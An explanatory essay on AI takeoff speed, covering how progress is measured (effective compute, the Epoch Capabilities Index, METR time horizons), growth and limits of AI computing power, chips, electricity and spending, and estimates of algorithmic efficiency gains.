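# How Quickly General Intelligence Could Be Created Once Key Capabilities Exist: What Sets the Speed of AI Progress

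## What exactly is the question, and how can the speed of progress be measured?

AI researchers use the term *takeoff speed* for the time it takes to go from very useful AI to AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, which is usually called general intelligence. Building better AI is itself cognitive work. It consists of coding, running experiments and choosing what to try, and AI that can do most of this has the key capabilities for speeding up the development of its successors. How long it would then take to reach general intelligence is an open question, and serious estimates range from months to decades.

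The question goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated the pace of that process as a separate question and measured it by the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond humans. Good thought the explosion was certain, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not follow, because improvements can get harder to find or the process can run short of something the machines cannot supply.

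### Where the clock starts and stops

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, argues that the more important period comes before Bostrom's starting point, between AI that falls short of humans but already has a huge effect and AI that matches them. Davidson therefore measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are also enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does those tasks.

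Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could start the measured period, and with a 50% threshold, the transformation might already be under way by then. The result also depends on which tasks the percentages cover. Davidson's simulation gives a median of 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for AI software and hardware research, probably because AI reaches 20% of the research tasks earlier, when it is still too weak to speed up progress much.

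The step from automated coding to expert level in every field is another interval again, so an estimate of two years for it would not contradict an estimate of five years for Davidson's. Companies also use their own endpoints. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, which is well above the level of a skilled professional.

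As of December 2026, AI can write code and do much of the work of running experiments, but it still depends on people for the most important choices about what to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which is more about deciding what to try. AI is well advanced in engineering. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. By Anthropic's own index, described in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has since August led 26% of the company's AI research and development and played some part in over 90% of it. AI is further behind in research. METR, a nonprofit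 in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside in 2026. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Capability and its effects

AI could improve explosively while economic output barely moved, or moved years later, so Davidson sees a problem with measuring the speed of AI progress by how long economic growth takes to rise, say, from 5% a year to 30%. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between research that is *automatable*, meaning AI can improve the technology as well as human researchers can at the same cost, and research that is *automated*, meaning AI actually does the work. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in those jobs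 for some time after research becomes automatable.

AI's technical progress can outpace its economic effect even before adoption is considered. AI improves most easily at verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically and with little effort, such as a proof or a program that has to pass a test. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at such tasks, including improving its own algorithms, without a matching gain in the broader abilities that people pay for. In a small example from METR's *Notes* for March 2026, software maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

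The speed of progress here means how quickly AI capabilities improve. AI's effects on the world are relevant when they change that speed, for instance when revenue from AI pays for more chips.

### Distance divided by speed

Computing power, algorithms, data and research labour drive AI capability. Computing power is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and has three uses. Training compute is the total used to produce a model. Experiment compute is used for research runs that do not produce the final model, and inference compute is used to run a trained model, including as a researcher. In Cunningham and colleagues' scheme, labour, existing AI, experiment compute and inference compute together produce better algorithms. These combine with training compute and data to produce more capable AI, which is then used to improve the algorithms further.

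Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, matching its accuracy at predicting text took about a 700th of the original training compute, so by that measure efficiency had risen about 700-fold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling training compute does.

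When progress is measured in effective compute, the time needed is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the factor by which effective compute must grow between the start line and the finish line, and the speed is the factor by which it grows each year. Because growth multiplies, both factors have to be in logarithms. Suppose, in round numbers, that training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 1.08 powers of ten. If general intelligence needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, or three powers of ten, it would take 3 divided by 1.08, or about 2.8 years.

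Now suppose both inputs grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Training compute then grows as much in six months as it used to in a year, so it grows 16-fold a year (4 × 4), and efficiency grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Effective compute grows 144-fold a year (16 × 9), and the wait falls to 1.4 years.

The size of the gap matters at least as much as the speed. Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them is a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from about 10 to about 100 million was plausible.

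| Growth in effective compute still needed | Years at 12-fold a year | Years at 144-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100-million-fold | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Nobody can measure the distance in advance. Davidson describes the guess as only weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology.

The speed of progress will not stay constant, and most of the disagreement about takeoff is about how it will change. Economists describe such changes with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If 1% more experiment compute made algorithms improve 0.4% faster, the elasticity would be 0.4. The *returns to research*, or *r*, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort therefore doubles efficiency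 if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. If the returns are high enough, AI that improves AI could produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is growth that keeps getting faster even though human labour and computing power stay fixed.

*Bottlenecks* counteract this. They are inputs whose shortage limits progress no matter how much of the other inputs is added. Even without a true bottleneck, speeding up one part of the process speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. *My picture of the present in AI* considers a case from 2026 in which AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only some of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, so AI progress as a whole becomes only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

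A deeper difficulty is that the problem may not be a distance at all. Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train general intelligence with the ideas of 2020, and that everything discovered since only reduces the amount needed. But if some necessary ability, perhaps learning continuously from experience on the job, does not appear at any scale without a new kind of method, there is no number to put in the left-hand column of the table. The wait would then depend on when someone, or some AI, has the right idea. The framework also leaves out data, training environments, and the delays between developing a system and putting it to use. I would still keep the calculation, but it works best as a way to see what an estimate depends on.

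### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Measuring what comes out is awkward because any one test wears out: once most models score near 100%, it can no longer separate the good from the better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many tests together. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the model's score as

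score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. A steep slope means that a small gain in capability brings a large jump in score, as one would expect when the questions are all about equally hard.

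These quantities can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had a computer find the values that come closest to reproducing those scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed it using WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark.

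The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores a model only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

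The original figures of Ho and colleagues also help show the size of the 1,000-fold gap in the example above. Using three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated how much capability rises with training compute when the training recipe stays the same. By their average estimate, 1,000 times the effective compute adds about 1.2 units on the original scale, slightly more than the step from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). Estimates from the individual families range from 0.8 to 1.4 units, so the average is only a rough guide.

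A single capability score doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on coding than their scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that relies on images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, some contain errors, and developers can tune their models to do well on them.

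Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. Epoch AI treats ten points as the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, but this follows from its assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve. Lewis compares this to IQ, where nobody can really say whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 130 to 145. Changes in the tests can therefore look like changes in the models. The ECI began to climb faster in 2024, about when models trained to reason step by step appeared, but new mathematics and coding benchmarks that suited such models arrived at about the same time. These benchmarks may explain the faster climb, though Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. The objection matters little for ranking models, but it matters more for claims about the size of an improvement, which a measurement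 of speed needs.

### The time horizon

METR measures AI ability in hours instead of points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long humans typically take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The original tasks took humans between 1 second and 16 hours, and most came from software engineering, machine learning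 and cybersecurity.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human did. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

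Thomas Kwa described further limits of time horizons as a measure in a note for METR (January 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Some work is worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take on, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

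The tasks are also unusually clean. METR scored them for "messiness", and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the longer ones averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. That gap is a serious problem for predicting when AI can do research.

By 2026 the measure had started to run out of hard tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it placed Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more at long horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

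### What "twice as fast" means

Lewis argues that the ECI and the time horizon show nearly the same trend on different scales, although on a chart the ECI rises in close to a straight line while the time horizon curves steeply upward. The numbers support this, since five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. Steady gains in points therefore correspond to repeated doublings in hours.

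There is no special reason to treat either axis as the true one. In the data Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If the length of the horizon measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Comparing rates on one scale is safer. "Twice as fast" then means that the ECI gains points at double the earlier rate, or that the time horizon takes half as long to double. The change from 12-fold to 144-fold growth in effective compute in the example is a similar doubling.

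Neither scale has a point that corresponds to general intelligence, though. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. There is little data on how much faster. Changing only the assumption about this in the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecasting model, moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

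## How much computing power will there be, and what limits its growth?

Effective compute grows partly because companies buy more chips. A leading AI lab has to divide its chips between training, experiments and running finished models. More training compute makes the next model more capable, and more experiment compute lets researchers test more ideas. Once AI can do research, the chips that run models also add to the research workforce, because each extra copy of a model can work as another researcher.

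In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute and experiments took the rest, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Running models as part of the research is a newer and fast-growing use of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. By October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

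### Why the published growth rates differ

Estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing range from about 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year. They differ mostly because they count different things.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
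| Peak speed of all AI chips sold so far | year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity of all those chips to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Computing power of the largest single site | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold |

The 2.5-fold figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI had earlier published a figure of 3.3-fold, which it described as growth in "total available computing capacity". Both figures describe trends in quarterly chip sales, not in the stock of chips, as Emberson makes clear in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The older trend starts in 2022, so it includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they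 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Sales and the total stock of computing power also grow at different rates for a while, even when sales grow steadily. Suppose companies buy 1 unit of computing power in the first year and their purchases then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units. The stock rises from 1 unit to 3.5, 9.75 and then 25.4. Its annual growth slows from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold and then 2.6-fold, approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales.

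The 4.6-fold figure differs from the others, and it matters most for how many AI researchers the world's chips could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures chips by how much agent work they can serve, while their peak speed grew only 2.6-fold. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when the model already holds 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of context in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the size and speed of the memory as well as on arithmetic. By this measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has the capacity of eight H200s from the previous generation.

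Epoch AI expects a smaller gain, 2.2-fold, from the next step, to Nvidia's VR200. The index is also an estimate of what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was about half the predicted figure.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates about 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a likely range of 4 to 6. The recent part of the trend is uncertain because labs have published little about training compute since 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

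### How many AI researchers could a lab run?

A lab that has just trained a capable model already has the hardware to run many copies of it. In training, the chips pass each token through the model and then work backwards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The two steps together take about three times as much arithmetic as the first step alone.

Suppose a lab trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could do enough arithmetic for the finished model to process 90 trillion tokens, or 900 billion a day. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. At that rate, the training chips alone could support nearly 40,000 AI workers. If final training runs use only a tenth of the lab's research compute, its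 other research chips could support many more.

This calculation is too generous in one respect, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and for each new token the chips have to fetch the weights and the stored context from memory. Epoch AI modelled these delays for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with about a trillion weights, and adjusted the results to match 111 test runs of the model's predecessor. It estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips, close relatives of the GB300, would produce about 400,000 output tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists a similar rate, 486,141 tokens a second, for DeepSeek R1, another large open model, on the same number of chips.

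Longer inputs greatly reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that with 128,000 input tokens per request, the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second, or about 150 per chip.

The other assumption is how many tokens an AI researcher would need in a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's use amounts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The number of researchers is then

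chips × output tokens per second per chip × 86,400 seconds ÷ output tokens per researcher per day.

For a lab with 100,000 GB200 chips, this gives:

| Output tokens per researcher per day | Short inputs (5,600 per second per chip) | Long inputs (150 per second per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 48 million | 1.3 million |
| 5 million | 9.7 million | 260,000 |
| 25 million | 1.9 million | 52,000 |

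The largest known site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*. That equals roughly 440,000 GB200s, which would more than quadruple every number in the table.

The count is lower for the strongest models, which cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times the price, and if about half of that was profit, as Epoch AI guesses, it cost nearly four times as much to run. The count falls further because a lab needs most of its chips for customers, training and experiments. The estimate of 52,000 researchers, which assumes long inputs and 25 million tokens a day, drops to 1,300 if the model costs four times as much to run and only a tenth of the chips are available.

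I would not rely much on the millions in the left-hand column, because research agents work with long inputs. But the right-hand column probably understates throughput, since it assumes that the model rereads all 128,000 tokens for every request. Agents can keep most of their context in memory between steps, as Epoch AI's newer index assumes.

The token figures are a bigger weakness because they describe people who use AI as a tool. An AI that does the whole job, including all the failed attempts, might need far more tokens. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses a simpler rule that one H100 can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5. By that rule, 100,000 GB200s could run about 2.5 million workers, and the world's chips could run about 100 million.

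Even 1,300 capable researchers working around the clock would add substantially to a lab's staff. But they would still need chips for their experiments, and the supply of chips may limit what they can discover.

### Chips, power and money

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model. Advanced packaging connects them closely enough for data to move quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025.

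Earlier growth was easier. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch that capacity to AI. That source of growth will run out, but production can still rise sharply. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

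Chips also need electricity. AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a figure from Pilz and colleagues that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved about 1.34-fold a year. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, electricity use has to grow nearly 1.9-fold a year. It would pass 100 gigawatts by late 2027 and 190 by late 2028.

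So far, construction in the United States is growing at about that pace. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) counts 58 gigawatts of data centres under construction, for AI and other uses, compared with 65 already operating. Developers started 38 gigawatts in the past twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve. Starts fell 28% in the third quarter of 2026, but October was the second-biggest month on record.

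Local opposition could do more to slow construction. Nine states, with 41% of planned US capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the promised pauses would affect projects that have not broken ground, so they would reduce capacity a few years from now.

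Money may be the tightest limit. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest US cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, and reports an estimate that this spending is growing 76% a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply 2.6-fold growth a year (1.76 × 1.49), almost exactly what Epoch AI measures in chips. More than half of the growth therefore seems to come from higher spending. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each year would grow only about 1.5-fold annually.

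Spending cannot rise by 76% a year for long, because by 2030 it would exceed $7 trillion, nearly a quarter of current US economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the companies' capital spending was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues note in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railway, electricity and dot-com booms all brought recessions or crashes before the technologies had fully paid off. A crash would leave existing chips in place but cut the number added each year.

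Construction time limits growth in computing power even when money is plentiful. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Dünya, and the local grid has to be able to supply it. New chip plants generally take longer. If AI suddenly became much better at research in 2027, companies could order more chips immediately, but most of the extra capacity would arrive years later. A takeoff that lasted less than two years would have to run mainly on hardware that already existed or was under construction when it began.

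### What a slowdown in training compute would do

Training compute has outgrown chip supply partly because training runs have become longer. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's figures for leading models since 2018, which show that the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate. After five years, a three-month run would have grown to almost two years, and later runs using better chips and algorithms would overtake it before it finished. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, close to the growth in chip sales.

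The practical limit on the size of a training run is how many chips a single company can pay for, power and connect, not how many exist in the world. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In early 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 17 million H100s, and together they could have done that run in less than a day at typical efficiency.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. It argues that spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so the growth of training compute must eventually fall. In the paper's model, this also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms. The growth of METR's time horizon then falls in proportion. Under OpenAI's own compute projections,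 a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The earlier example of a 1,000-fold gap in effective compute shows how much this link matters. With training compute growing 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, closing the gap took 2.8 years. If training compute grows only 2-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, and efficiency still grows 3-fold, closing the gap takes 3.9 years. If efficiency growth slows in the same proportion, to about 1.7-fold a year, it takes 5.6 years, twice as long as in the original example.

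The key question is whether AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without a growing supply of compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that a self-sustaining acceleration of that kind cannot happen, so the long delays it projects are not evidence against one. In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, including a shortage of training compute, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

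### Can revenue pay for faster growth?

Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms stopped improving. Leaving data aside, this would happen if the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute, multiplied by the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, were greater than 1. Doubling a lab's training compute would have to improve its AI enough to more than double its revenue, and the lab would have to spend the extra money on chips.

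AI companies' revenue has grown fast. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4-fold a year.

But this doesn't show that the condition holds. Revenue also rises because algorithms improve and more people adopt AI, so nobody knows how much revenue extra training compute would earn by itself. Investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of the labs' spending. Their money lets the labs buy chips before the revenue arrives, but it also makes the loop depend on investors' confidence.

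The supply of chips also limits growth, however much money is available. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. The price of computing power had historically fallen about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Renting an H100 then cost about $2 an hour, and the price could rise much further if one chip can do the work of several people who each earn $50 an hour. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but in the meantime a lab gives up more revenue when it uses its chips for research instead of selling access to them.

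The leading labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and much of the world's AI computing power is still outside the top labs. If a lab started with a tenth of the world's total and grew 4-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need all of it after just over five years.

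## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms?

Effective compute also grows when labs learn to reach the same capability with less training compute. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2-fold to 20-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take ten years at the low end and a little over two at the high end.

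### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly from a finished model, so they infer it by comparing models from different years. In a 2026 review of the estimates, Epoch AI describes two ways of doing this.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models needed to reach it. If one model got there with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and another with 2 × 10²⁴ in 2025, efficiency rose 5-fold in a year. But few models land on the same level, and developers often keep their training compute secret. With so few data points, unusual pairs of models can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that 5-fold monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold.

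The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. In its simplest form, the equation is

capability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years + constant.

Here *a* is the number of points gained from ten times the compute with the same methods, and *b* is the number gained from a year of better methods with the same compute. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*b*/*a*). If *a* is 1 point and *b* is half a point, efficiency grows by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

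This method uses more data, but its answer depends on the equation being right. The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, fitting the equation cannot show how much of their lead comes from each. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, for this reason, growth could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Sam McCandlish says that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

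### Why the estimates differ

Many models of AI progress rely on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. It found that from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly threefold a year. The study covers only *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most later estimates of efficiency growth are higher. Epoch AI lists several, including a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, and adds its own best guess.

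| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu's study, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

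The estimates' ranges overlap heavily, so they disagree less than their central figures suggest. Even with the same data, the estimate depends on the method. Ho and colleagues got 6-fold from their main approach, about 10-fold from comparing models directly and 20-fold from an ordinary regression.

Some of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Labs now do a lot of work in *post-training*, when they teach a pretrained model to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. The 2024 study deliberately excludes this work, and the later ones capture it only partly. The omission can be large. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, early models that reasoned step by step did as well on science and mathematics tests as models without such reasoning would have done with roughly ten times the training compute, though they also cost much more to run. Epoch AI intends its 10-fold guess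 to include post-training, but labs publish too little about the compute they use for it to work out a trend.

Tuning models to benchmarks may also make the newer figures somewhat too high. Epoch AI thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models that improve on benchmarks usually improve on other tasks too.

Another way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Better methods lower that price, but so do cheaper chips and competition that reduces profits. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study, tried to isolate the effect of better methods. It used only open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026. The post also quotes a guess of about 4-fold from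 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both figures are close to the 2024 estimate, but the agreement may be partly luck, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the cost of training one, and methods can improve one without the other.

A single comparison within one company supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates an algorithmic gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

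### Two changes that explain most of the gain

The 2024 study's estimate of nearly 3-fold algorithmic progress a year compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that total by combining the gains from individual inventions.

They began with ablation experiments, which involve removing one improvement from a modern training recipe and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to predict text equally well. They tested five kinds of component in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models: activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with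 the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. When the researchers combined the changes, they got only a 7.9-fold improvement, because the effects partly overlapped.

Published estimates suggest that some untested changes may also contribute. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, may multiply the gain by 2, better datasets by 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by 1.6. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

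Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained networks of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and Epoch AI reads their results as showing a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. The later refinements to the Transformer saved about the same fraction of compute at every size, because Transformers with and without them improved with scale at almost the same rate.

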